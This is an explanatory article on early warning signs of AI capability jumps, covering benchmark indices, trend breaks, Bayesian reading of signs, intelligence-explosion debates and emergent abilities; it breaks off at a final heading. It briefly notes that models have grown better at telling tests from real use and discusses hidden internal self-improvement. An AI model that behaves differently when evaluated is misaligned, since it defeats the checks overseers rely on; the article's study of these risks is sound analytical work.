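# Early warning signs of rapid jumps in AI capability

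## What counts as a capability jump and as a warning of one

A capability jump in artificial intelligence (AI) is a gain in what AI systems can do that is much larger than expected from the earlier trend over the same period. An early warning sign is something observable beforehand that suggests a jump is more likely than it had seemed. Researchers have proposed many such signs, including an ability that appears once models reach a certain size, a tenfold increase in the computing power behind a model, a bend in a chart of test scores, software that works unaided for longer stretches, systems that learn by competing against themselves, and AI that speeds up AI research. These signs matter because safeguards and laws take months or years to prepare, and a developer or government that learns of a jump only when it arrives has to improvise.

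People use "jump" to mean several different things, and how far any of these signs can be trusted depends on which meaning they have in mind. Telling the meanings apart requires some understanding of how developers build AI systems and how people measure them.

### How developers build and measure a model

The systems discussed here are mostly large language models and their descendants. Each is a neural network, made of simple processing units whose connections have adjustable strengths, called weights. In pretraining, the developer feeds the network an enormous amount of text, has it predict what comes next, and adjusts the weights after each error. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), to which over 100 independent experts contributed, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model. Its pretraining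 loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen before, so lower is better.

Developers then refine the base model. Their most important tool is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. The method suits mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Since 2024 developers have used it to produce reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer and use more computing power on each question. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent improvements have come increasingly from this later stage and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from size alone. Someone who tracked only the size of pretraining runs in 2024 would have missed this shift.

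Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) used to train a model. Training methods also improve, so the same number of operations produces a better model each year. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying training compute by the gain in efficiency. A run with three times the operations and methods three times as efficient is a ninefold increase in effective compute.

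To find out what a model can do, researchers give it a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmarks wear out. MMLU, an examination across 57 subjects that dates from 2020, was meant to be hard for years, and leading models now score above 90% on it. A nearly perfect score leaves no room to register further progress, and a benchmark on which every model scores zero is no more use. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. Their equation is

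score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how steeply scores rise, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes a rescaled and regularly updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). One can object, as *General capability* does, that the intervals on any such scale are products of modelling assumptions.

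An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a code runner. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, rates agents by their time horizon, which is the length of task they complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human would take to do the work.

### Steps, trend breaks and thresholds

Suppose a capability index has been rising by five points every six months. The table shows three ways it might continue. The last column gives the result of the equation above for the steady series, with a task difficulty of 120 and α = 0.5.

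| Half-year | Steady | One-off step | Trend break | Success at the task, steady series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0% |
| 1 | 105 | 105 | 105 | 0% |
| 2 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 1% |
| 3 | 115 | 125 | 120 | 8% |
| 4 | 120 | 130 | 130 | 50% |
| 5 | 125 | 135 | 140 | 92% |
| 6 | 130 | 140 | 150 | 99% |

A jump is defined here as a gain of at least three times the usual amount within a half-year, and a trend break as a lasting change of slope. The series with the one-off step contains a jump, because it gains fifteen points in a half-year when the trend would have given five. It has no trend break, because the old pace resumes at once. In the series with a trend break, the pace doubles and stays doubled, but no half-year qualifies as a jump. A longer window would not change that, because the gain over any span is never more than twice what the old trend would have given. The series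 would contain a jump only if the threshold were lowered to twice the usual gain. Both series stand at 130 at half-year 4, so an observer who had only that reading and the starting point could not tell them apart. Two half-years later they are ten points apart, and the gap is growing.

Real data mix one-off steps with changes in slope. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* suggests measuring a departure from trend by how many years the old pace would have taken to produce the same gain. On Epoch AI's figures, the best ECI score was 130.0 in June 2024 and 136.6 in September, when OpenAI released o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models. Epoch's fitted trend for non-reasoning models is six points a year, so the 6.6-point gain was about 13 months of progress in under three months. The margin of error on o1-mini's score alone gives a range of about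 6 to 16 months. After that, the leading score climbed by 14 points a year. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds both a one-off step and a slope two to three times steeper on three of its four measures, though several smoothly accelerating curves also fit each measure well.

Identifying a jump requires a fixed baseline. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out that if the reference period moves forward with the data, a steady acceleration also raises the baseline and may never register as a break. Their test divides a company's recent rate of improvement, measured over at least three months, by its rate in a fixed earlier period. For Anthropic, they use the company's own variant of the ECI, on which its best model's score rose from 145 in November 2025 to 161 in April 2026, with the release of Claude Mythos Preview. That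 is a rate of 43.6 points a year, 2.7 times the earlier rate of 16.4. Mythos would therefore count as a break if the threshold were a doubling, but not under the fivefold threshold that Anterola and colleagues propose.

The steady series contains neither a step nor a trend break, but it can still produce an unpleasant surprise. Success at the task rises from 8% to 92% within a year while the index grows at its usual pace. This is a threshold crossing, in which a smooth rise passes a level where some harm or use becomes possible. AI Impacts gives the example of boats, which may improve gradually for centuries before one can reach the next island. It also gives a reason to expect fewer such surprises than one might think. If crossing a level is worth a great deal, builders will put in more effort until the cost offsets most of the gain, so value for money should rise smoothly even where performance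 jumps. This argument has some force for thresholds that people are paying to reach, but less for a harmful ability that arrives as a by-product of general improvement, because nobody was spending money to reach it.

Software security offers a possible case. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) counted around 1,500 serious software flaws disclosed by 21 notable organisations in June 2026. That was more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had described in April as able to discover such flaws autonomously. A crossing would produce a rise like this, but Anthropic's index had also steepened by then, and the number of disclosures depends on how many people use a model to search old code as well as on how good the model is.

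### What to ask of a sign

Lead time is the interval between a sign becoming visible and the jump it warns of. Delays in detection shorten it. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, a doubling in the pace of progress took two to three months to detect under moderate noise, and detection took about four times as long when noise rose from half the baseline level to four times the baseline. A trend break is therefore a poor warning of the acceleration that produces it, which has already begun by the time the break is detected, though it may be a decent warning of a larger jump later. Calculating lead time also requires a date for the jump, which depends on the measure used. Epoch AI dates the 2024 acceleration to April on the ECI and to October on METR's time horizon. A sign that appeared in July would have come three months before the acceleration on METR's measure but three months after it on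 the ECI.

A false alarm is a sign with no jump after it, and a miss is a jump with no sign before it. It is easy to avoid either error alone. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down*, a study of stock-market crashes, found that strongly rising variability preceded every known crash but also gave seven false alarms. In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) treat the choice of a cut-off as a trade-off between the two errors, and find that both can be severe for the common indicators of ecological collapse, even under favourable assumptions. The same trade-off appears in AI data. Ho and colleagues built a detector that looks for a doubling of pace. Run on the historical record, it found an acceleration of 1.95 times in April 2024, just too small to count as an alarm. A slightly lower threshold would have caught this acceleration but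 would also have produced more false alarms.

Measuring too coarsely can also lead to missed jumps. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a model of learning in which a network acquires abilities abruptly, one at a time, while its overall loss falls smoothly because the abilities matter for text that occurs at different frequencies. Under this model, a smooth aggregate curve is not evidence against jumps in individual abilities.

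Some signs are visible only to developers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outsiders know little about systems that companies use internally before releasing them, or without ever releasing them. The essay *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* says that the most important thing to watch on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI) is probably AI speeding up AI research, and that people outside the leading laboratories are unlikely to be able to see it. Such a sign may give the public no lead time, even if it appears early inside a company.

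People can also game a sign, changing the reading without changing what it is supposed to measure. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the most common way this happens, which is that test questions leak into training data or developers optimise for a well-known benchmark, and scores rise faster than ability. This produces false alarms. People worry more about gaming that hides progress, because it can cause a real jump to be missed. Anterola and colleagues observe that a company could stay under a limit on its rate of progress by delaying a release, since outsiders date a model from its publication. Models have also become better at telling a test from real use, which complicates measurement.

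### What one warning is worth

Suppose a sign appears before 80% of jumps. It is tempting to conclude that when the sign appears, a jump is 80% likely. The conclusion does not follow, and the size of the error depends on two further numbers: how often the sign appears when no jump is coming, and how common jumps are. Bayes' rule combines them. With J for a jump in the coming half-year and S for the sign,

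P(J given S) = P(S given J) × P(J) / [P(S given J) × P(J) + P(S given no J) × P(no J)].

Suppose jumps occur in 10% of half-years and the sign also appears in 20% of ordinary ones. Out of 100 half-years, 10 bring a jump, and the sign precedes 8 of them. It also appears in 18 of the 90 ordinary half-years. The sign therefore appears 26 times and a jump follows 8 of them, so the chance of a jump when the sign appears is about 31%. That is about three times the 10% base rate but still well below even odds.

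Cutting false alarms would make the sign more reliable than catching every jump would. If the sign appeared in only 5% of ordinary half-years, the chance of a jump on seeing it would be 64% (0.08 divided by 0.125). If false alarms stayed at 20% but the sign preceded every jump, the chance would be only 36%. The base rate matters as much. Someone who thinks jumps happen in 1% of half-years should read the original sign as a 4% chance of a jump, so two people can agree about a sign's record and still disagree about whether to act on it. The absence of the sign is also informative, since in the original example it lowers the chance of a jump from 10% to about 3%.

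Confusing the chance of a warning sign given a jump with the chance of a jump given the sign is a version of the prosecutor's fallacy. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, show how it enters research on past events. They simulated animal populations under constant conditions, with nothing pushing them towards collapse, and selected the 266 that died out by chance. Many of these showed the textbook warning signs shortly before dying out, because a run of bad luck looks like a trend while it lasts. Searching for whatever changed before the AI advances of 2024 carries the same risk. The remedy is to examine the half-years without a jump just as closely.

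AI has hardly had enough half-years, with or without a jump, to measure these rates. Epoch's index data begin in March 2022, which gives fewer than ten half-years, and a 10% base rate would yield about one jump in that time. The error rates in the literature come from simulated data. Ho and colleagues got false alarms in 38% of simulated series that contained no acceleration, with a range from 14% to 54%. *Jolting Technologies* (Orban, 2025) reports 5% to 15% for a different detector looking for a different pattern, also in simulation, and says that a test on real data must wait until suitable data exist. These figures depend at least as much on the simulations as on how AI actually progresses. A second or third jump would not settle much either, because a sign that precedes only half of all jumps still has a one in four chance of preceding both of any two. The 80%, 20% and 10% in the example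 are therefore guesses, and any other numbers would be too for now.

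## Four views on whether a jump would give warning

There are too few half-years on record to measure how often a sign has correctly predicted a jump. People instead rely on their views of how AI progress works to choose which signs to watch and to decide whether to expect any sign at all. Most of the debate involves four such views. They overlap, and several of the researchers below accept parts of more than one.

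### Smooth progress that people can extrapolate

Some researchers think AI progress is smooth and looks jumpy only to people who measure it badly. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) quotes a scientist at a leading AI company who objects to describing self-improving AI as something that doesn't exist today but that somebody will one day get working. The scientist says the change "seems much more gradual". Past shocks also fit this view. In 2016 the program AlphaGo astonished the public by beating Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect abrupt change, grant in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* that researchers could afterwards plot how the methods had been improving in the background.

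If that is right, forecasters can get a warning by finding a good measure and extrapolating its trend. METR's time horizon is the favourite candidate. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) calls the time-horizon trend somewhat uniform and therefore unusually helpful for medium-term forecasts. Another company scientist told Field and colleagues that with such a trend "you can put it on a calendar", and guessed that a 40-hour time horizon was perhaps five doublings away.

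The predicted date depends heavily on the trend's slope. METR at first found a doubling about every seven months. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives a doubling time of about three months since 2024. Counting from September 2025, when the interviews ended, five doublings would reach the 40-hour mark in August 2028 at the older pace (35 months) or December 2026 at the newer one (15 months). If the newer pace holds, someone relying on the older trend would correctly expect the milestone but predict it 20 months too late. People who hold this view therefore watch both the level a trend has reached and any lasting departure from it.

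A smooth curve can also leave little time to react. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate exponential growth with bacteria that double every hour in a dish. If the dish is full at hour 40, it is less than 1% full at hour 33. Someone who counts the bacteria from the start has ample warning, but waiting until the colony is easy to see leaves only a few hours.

### Thresholds that nobody can locate

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that METR's curve is roughly exponential, but they deny that a smooth input guarantees a smooth result. Their first example is nuclear fission. In a mass of uranium, neutrons split atoms, which release more neutrons. The multiplication factor is the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces in the next generation. Suppose a thousand neutrons start a reaction that runs for a thousand generations. With a factor of 0.99, an average of 0.04 neutrons remain at the end.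 With a factor of 1.01, there are about 21 million. Adding a little uranium is enough to raise the factor from 0.99 to 1.01, and the individual collisions are the same in both cases.

Their second example is human evolution. Human and chimpanzee brains have the same main parts, including a visual cortex, an amygdala and a hippocampus. Human brains are wired somewhat differently and have a more developed prefrontal cortex, but they have no extra module for engineering. The main anatomical difference is that the human brain is three or four times larger. Our ancestors' brains grew gradually, and at some point during that growth a gap opened between chimpanzees and a species that goes to the Moon. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that intelligence has at least one threshold, and that AI may have one too.

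AI systems often grow by a factor of three or four. GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable weights), and an unofficial estimate for GPT-4, four years later, is 1.8 trillion. This thousandfold increase amounts to a factor of four about every ten months. The frequency of such increases supports the analogy with chimpanzees and humans, but it also counts against it, because AI went through roughly five of them without a jump as large as the one between the two species. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody knows what carried humans over the threshold, not that the next increase will carry AI over it. The cause may have been communication, abstract thought, something nobody has considered, or a mixture in which every ingredient had to be good enough. Without knowing which, nobody can inspect a model and tell how near it is to such a threshold.

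Human evolution is only one episode, but it makes thresholds in intelligence plausible without any assumption about software. However, natural selection had no goal of producing engineers, whereas AI companies spend heavily on the abilities they expect to sell, so AI Impacts' argument about valuable thresholds applies to them. Humans also had brains of about the modern size for well over a hundred thousand years before they farmed. The gap opened quickly by evolutionary standards, and much of it came from knowledge that people accumulated afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves note that AI systems had some knowledge of language and science from the beginning, so the human thresholds may not apply to AI.

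A further difficulty with the fission example is that a reactor approaching criticality gives excellent warning, because physicists can measure the multiplication factor and know that its critical value is one. A threshold is dangerous in the way Yudkowsky and Soares describe only where people have no theory for deciding what to measure. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is true of AI, so they name no dependable sign. The closest they come is a list of missing pieces that might make everything "click", such as long-term memory and the ability to keep learning after training. Toner and colleagues rank the ability to keep learning among the most valuable things to track, and add that good measures of it hardly exist.

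Smooth trends so far are not evidence against this view, because trends would also look smooth before a hidden threshold. This makes the view hard to refute, but also hard to get warnings from. It implies that people should act before any sign appears. Yudkowsky and Soares say that their larger claim, that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, does not depend on thresholds or speed. They care about thresholds because thresholds would leave people less time to respond.

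### A feedback loop in AI research

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for an abrupt rise in AI capability (quoted in Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

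"Unquestionably" is too strong. Good's definition implies that the machine could design a better one, but not that the next improvement would arrive sooner than the last, because improvements may get harder to find faster than the designers get better at finding them. Researchers now compare these two rates using a quantity called the returns to research effort, or r.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, rebuilt the argument with weaker requirements. Their machine only has to be able to replace any remote worker in research and development (R&D) at a leading AI company, rather than surpass people at everything. They also hold the stock of computer chips constant, so the whole acceleration comes from better software. A company can use improved software almost at once, whereas new chips require factories. Eth and Davidson see two main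 obstacles. A fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments can run in parallel, and training each new generation of AI could take months. They think there are plausible ways around both, such as training methods that need less computation.

Eth and Davidson say explicitly that this argument does not require a discontinuity. They expect progress to speed up on the way to full automation, so a trend line might give some warning. Measures of computing power would not, because capability would rise while the hardware stayed the same. This matters for governments because most proposals for regulating AI use computing power to decide which systems deserve attention.

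Chan and colleagues updated the case in September 2026. The group of 22 includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, as well as researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They describe recent progress as rapid but largely steady, which is close to the view of the people who extrapolate, and ask what could end that steadiness. In the mechanism they describe, AI systems enlarge the research workforce as they become better and faster at research, and the larger workforce produces better AI systems. They estimate that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, a single leading company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now.

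They name four kinds of friction: ideas become harder to find, experiments need chips and training needs data, some tasks resist automation, and some processes take time. They describe the evidence that a loop could overcome all four as preliminary and sometimes mixed. For instance, they concede that if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone could not drive an explosion. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that truly runaway growth is harder to reach than recent models imply. Chan and colleagues nevertheless judged that the newest systems were probably nearing the productivity gains a loop would need.

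Yudkowsky and Soares also list such a loop among the possible thresholds. Chan and colleagues, unlike them, think people can measure how close it is. They would watch the share of research contributions that AI systems produce and how quickly training methods become more efficient. Both are internal to companies, so they want governments to consider compulsory reporting. Toner and colleagues describe the alternative, in which research accelerates enormously in secret and outsiders notice little until the resulting systems start to operate in the world.

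Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and one of Chan's co-authors, thinks full automation of AI research is coming and would lead to a "nearly-impossible-to-forecast future" (*Import AI 455*, 2026). Trend lines fitted to earlier years would then be of little use, so a warning would have to come before AI research was fully automated.

### Bottlenecks that set the pace

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University made the best-known case against this expectation in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, so "normal" did not mean trivial. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They think the pace of change in society will depend more on human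 and organisational change than on capability. If AI speeds up drug discovery, for example, patients still wait for clinical trials, and faster trials require changes to institutions.

This is mostly a claim about AI's effects, so one can accept it and still expect a capability jump. A model could become far more capable in a month while hospitals took years to use it. The part of the view that bears on jumps is about AI research, where progress could be limited by computing power, data from real experiments, research judgement, or a bottleneck nobody has noticed because it is not yet slowing progress. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Kapoor and Narayanan give two examples of bottlenecks that were noticed late. Few people saw the importance of good practice environments for reinforcement learning, or of energy infrastructure for data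 centres, until developers needed them.

Their main tool is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to work out how much a partial speed-up helps. If AI does a share p of the work s times faster and the rest goes at the old pace, then

overall speed-up = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s].

Suppose AI makes the tasks it helps with 100 times faster (s = 100). If it speeds up half of the work, the whole goes about twice as fast. At 90% the whole goes nine times as fast, and at 99% it goes 50 times as fast. So, as Kapoor and Narayanan say, AI can speed up most tasks dramatically while speeding up the whole only modestly. This should worry anyone looking for early warnings, because most of the acceleration comes from speeding up the last few per cent of the work. If a bottleneck lasted for years and was then removed, progress would jump, and the overall pace beforehand would have given little warning.

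Kapoor and colleagues think the bottleneck to watch is research without a clear right answer. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks that a computer can check and its performance on open-ended ones. Their evidence comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The team gave leading AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all of the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. According to the team's reading of the logs, the agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and responded to criticism by adding caveats instead of changing course. Both finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

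Two papers are a small sample, the reviewers knew that AI had written what they were grading, and the result depends partly on the software around the model. Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that they are known for a position in the debate, and they tried to offset this by recruiting collaborators who disagreed with them. Even so, the test is closer to real research than a benchmark is, because the agents could not have seen the answers in training or found them online. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat it regularly with newer models. If the original researchers accepted several AI-written papers in a row, that would be a warning sign that this side of the debate had specified in advance.

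Kapoor and Narayanan say it remains to be seen whether a feedback loop would need such research at all. They accept that agents already help make AI systems faster and cheaper to run, since a computer can check efficiency, and that quick progress there will continue. But lower running costs are also one way Chan's automated workforce grows. Both sides accept these efficiency gains but disagree about whether they alone could drive AI progress in general.

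Eryk Salvaggio doubts the "self" in "self-improvement". A system that improves itself needs a way to judge which changes are improvements, and he asks what would supply and revise that judgement. Automatic checks judge this in mathematics and programming, but people still do elsewhere, and a group of agents with the same training has little variety to draw on for new directions. He compares a closed loop of such agents to a microphone in front of its own speaker, which ends in noise. The comparison fits a model that trains on its own opinions better than it fits AI research, where an agent can change a training method, run it, and see whether the new model is better. That result comes from outside the loop. His question still applies to whatever such a run does not settle, including which problems are worth working on. For this part of his argument, he relies on the same two rejected papers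 as Kapoor and colleagues.

### How AI researchers divide

Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four used to. Nine were academics, from doctoral students to professors, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profit organisations. Most expected AI to progress from programming assistant to autonomous developer, but they disagreed about what would follow.

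The main division was between company researchers and academics. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through incremental improvement. Academics more often saw obstacles that would require new ideas, and were more sceptical of explosive growth. Company researchers said they had watched earlier objections fail one after another. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, in which talk of an intelligence explosion can make a person look like a crackpot, and sceptics pointed out that companies have investors to impress. These explanations for the division would hold whichever group turned out to be right, so the division itself is weak evidence about AI.

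The 25 agreed on more than this division suggests. Twenty put the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the possibility of recursive self-improvement. Fifteen distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and both optimists and sceptics often expected the ideas to be harder. When asked what would change their minds, they most often mentioned programming ability, including METR's time horizon. Many also expected the most important systems to be increasingly reserved for internal use, where the public would not see them. Field and colleagues put the number at 17 of the 25 in one place and at half of the 20 who gave a clear answer in another.

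Field and colleagues found some participants by searching for papers on "recursive self-improvement" and others through personal contacts, so the level of concern in the interviews is weak evidence of how concerned AI researchers are in general. The interviews are better evidence of how people reason. One author did the thematic coding alone and used Anthropic's model Claude to sort positions for the charts.

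### Why new data may not decide

Toner and colleagues reached a more discouraging conclusion. Their report comes from a closed workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in July 2025, with participants from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. People kept talking past one another because they had different models of automation in mind. The report describes four:

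- **Explosion:** AI does a growing share of the research, the productivity gain climbs from 20% to tenfold and far beyond, and faster progress removes each obstacle soon after it appears.
- **Fizzle:** AI does a growing share here too, but the research yields too little to sustain the acceleration, and capabilities level off early.
- **Amdahl's law:** some activities resist automation and hold back the whole, so people stay closely involved.
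- **Expanding pie:** progress may be very fast, but it keeps requiring new kinds of human contribution that AI cannot yet make.

Early observations fit all four views, and people who hold each view can explain away what doesn't fit. Toner and colleagues give the example of AI models that struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress thought this showed a lack of general intelligence, while those who expected fast progress thought the models just had poor tools and would soon catch up. People also interpret signs of progress differently. When AI takes over more research tasks, one person sees research getting closer to full automation, and another sees AI running out of easy tasks.

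The two sides disagree about how often a sign would appear if no jump were coming. This is worse than a disagreement about how common jumps are, because under Bayes' rule the same observation can then move one side a great deal and the other hardly at all. Work published since the workshop shows the same pattern. Kapoor and Narayanan say that even if agents learn to do open-ended research, further bottlenecks may slow progress. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth in their model if automation advances fast enough. Both statements may be true, so either side could keep its view after the next result.

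Toner and colleagues still want more data, and some of their indicators could help distinguish between the models. If people at AI companies keep taking on new kinds of work as AI takes over their old work, that would support the expanding pie model. They also rank research tasks in four levels, from engineering at the bottom, through running experiments and having ideas, to setting strategy at the top. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels, and they warn that little evidence of progress there may appear until shortly before full automation. As a partial remedy, they suggest measuring how long AI takes to move between the lower levels, which may help predict when it will reach the top. Information about what companies actually do is more realistic than any benchmark, but it tends to lag behind events.

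Some of the disagreement is nonetheless about matters that evidence can reach. The views part on these questions:

1. Do new abilities appear at a predictable increase in scale, or can one arrive with no visible run-up, as Yudkowsky and Soares fear?
2. What does a tenfold increase in compute foretell, if better software can raise capability on the same chips?
3. Does a break in a loss or benchmark trend warn of a larger jump, or only record an acceleration that has already begun?
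4. Does longer unaided work with tools signal a jump, or mainly show progress on tasks that a computer can check?
5. Do self-play and self-improving training loops go on producing gains, or do they converge as Salvaggio expects?
6. Would automated AI research keep accelerating by itself, or would harder problems, scarce chips and slow experiments wear the acceleration down?
7. Is AI already speeding up AI research, and by how much once the unautomated work is counted?
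8. Which signs moved before the jumps of 2024 to 2026, and which moved only afterwards?
9. Would anyone able to act see a warning in time, given how much of the evidence sits inside companies?

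## Do new abilities appear at a predictable increase in scale?

An emergent ability is one that smaller models lack and larger models have. If every new ability appeared after a fixed increase in training compute, such as tenfold, anyone who knew the size of a developer's next training run could roughly predict which new abilities it would produce. The dispute over whether abilities appear this regularly began with striking charts in 2022, and some of the best evidence is only months old.

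### The abrupt curves of 2022

By 2022, researchers knew that pretraining loss falls smoothly as developers add computing power, data and parameters. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez et al., 2022) contrasts this regularity with three published results. OpenAI's GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time, while the 13-billion-parameter model got 8% right and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80% right. On MMLU, where guessing earns 25%, DeepMind's Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, and the largest, with 280 billion, scored 60%. A family of Google models that write programs barely improved over two orders of magnitude in size, but then the share of their programs that solved a given problem rose from 6% to 13% when the size doubled.

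Loss falls smoothly as models are scaled up, but specific skills can appear abruptly. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to the weather, which is harder to predict for a single day than for a season.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave the definition above and collected dozens more cases, plotting them against training compute. On a set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of compute, then rose sharply at 2 × 10²² FLOP. Google's LaMDA models rose sharply at 10²³. On MMLU, models trained with about 10²² FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better. A forecaster who had only the smaller models' scores would have seen a flat line and could not have told from it where the rise would begin.

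Flat scores have also misled experts about why a model fails. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute. Its developers suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be the cause, and proposed a different design. Google's PaLM later scored above chance with the same general design and about eight times the compute.

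### How all-or-nothing scoring produces a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the researchers' choice of score had created most of these jumps. Suppose a task takes L steps, and the model earns credit only if every step is right. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

P(whole task) = p × p × … × p = p^L.

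In an addition problem, a step is one digit of the answer. The table shows how the same improvement in p affects results on tasks of different lengths.

| Success per step | 1 step | 5 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 80% | 33% | 0.001% |
| 0.90 | 90% | 59% | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 77% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 95% | 61% |
| 0.999 | 99.9% | 99.5% | 95% |

When a model's chance of completing a single step, p, rises by 10%, from 0.90 to 0.99, its chance of completing a 50-step task rises more than a hundredfold, even though the model itself has improved only gradually.

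Schaeffer and colleagues link p to model size through the loss. If the loss on a step is ℓ, the chance of getting that step right is e^(−ℓ), and the chance of getting all L steps right is e^(−Lℓ). A task with ten times as many steps therefore needs a tenth of the loss per step for the same chance of success. If ℓ falls in proportion to N^(−a), where N is the number of parameters and a measures how fast the model family improves, this takes a model 10^(1/a) times larger. That is a hundredfold increase if a = 0.5 and a tenfold increase if a = 1. Even under these simple assumptions, there is no universal ratio between scale and ability, because the ratio depends on how quickly a particular model family improves at a particular kind of step.

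Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument's predictions. They took GPT-3's answers to arithmetic problems and rescored them by how many digits needed correcting. Under this score, performance improved smoothly with model size instead of jumping. They also generated more test questions and found that even the small models were right more often than chance. A small test can miss such low accuracy, because a model that succeeds 0.5% of the time has a 61% chance of scoring zero on 100 questions. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two scores. One requires the answer to match exactly, and the other gives credit only if the model ranks the correct option first. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced "emergent" abilities in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, by scoring them harshly.

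Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer fell in small models even while accuracy stayed flat. But they noted that this did not let them predict the scale at which accuracy would rise sharply, and that jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which have no long chain of steps. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) later scored models on MMLU and a test of common sense using a continuous measure, the probability they gave to the correct answer, and still found a flat stretch followed by a rise.

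The formula also assumes that each step succeeds or fails independently, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is not exactly true. If a model has either learned the method or not, its mistakes occur together, and it completes the whole task more often than p^L. The formula also fails for an agent that detects and corrects its mistakes. The number of steps is therefore a rough guide to how late an ability will appear, but a poor basis for predicting the date.

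### Why an explained jump can still do harm

People who use a model need the whole task to succeed. A program with one wrong line in fifty may not run, and a break-in to a computer network that fails at the last step gains the attacker nothing. If p rises from 0.95 to 0.99, a fifty-step attack goes from working one time in thirteen to working more often than not. An attacker who can make ten attempts reaches better-than-even odds at a lower p. The chance of at least one success in ten is 5% when p is 0.90 and 55% when p is 0.95. The mirage argument explains the curve, but the attack is just as real, and the jump is a threshold crossing in the sense used earlier.

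The argument does help with warning. If success at single steps improves long before success at the whole task, evaluators who give partial credit can see the improvement coming. They have to identify the steps and grade them separately, which is easy for addition and hard for a task like planning a fraud. Partial credit can also cause false alarms, because scores on single steps tend to improve with every larger model, whether the whole task is about to become feasible or is still far off. Evaluators therefore also need to know how high a partial score must be before the whole task becomes feasible.

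### Predicting an ability that no model has yet

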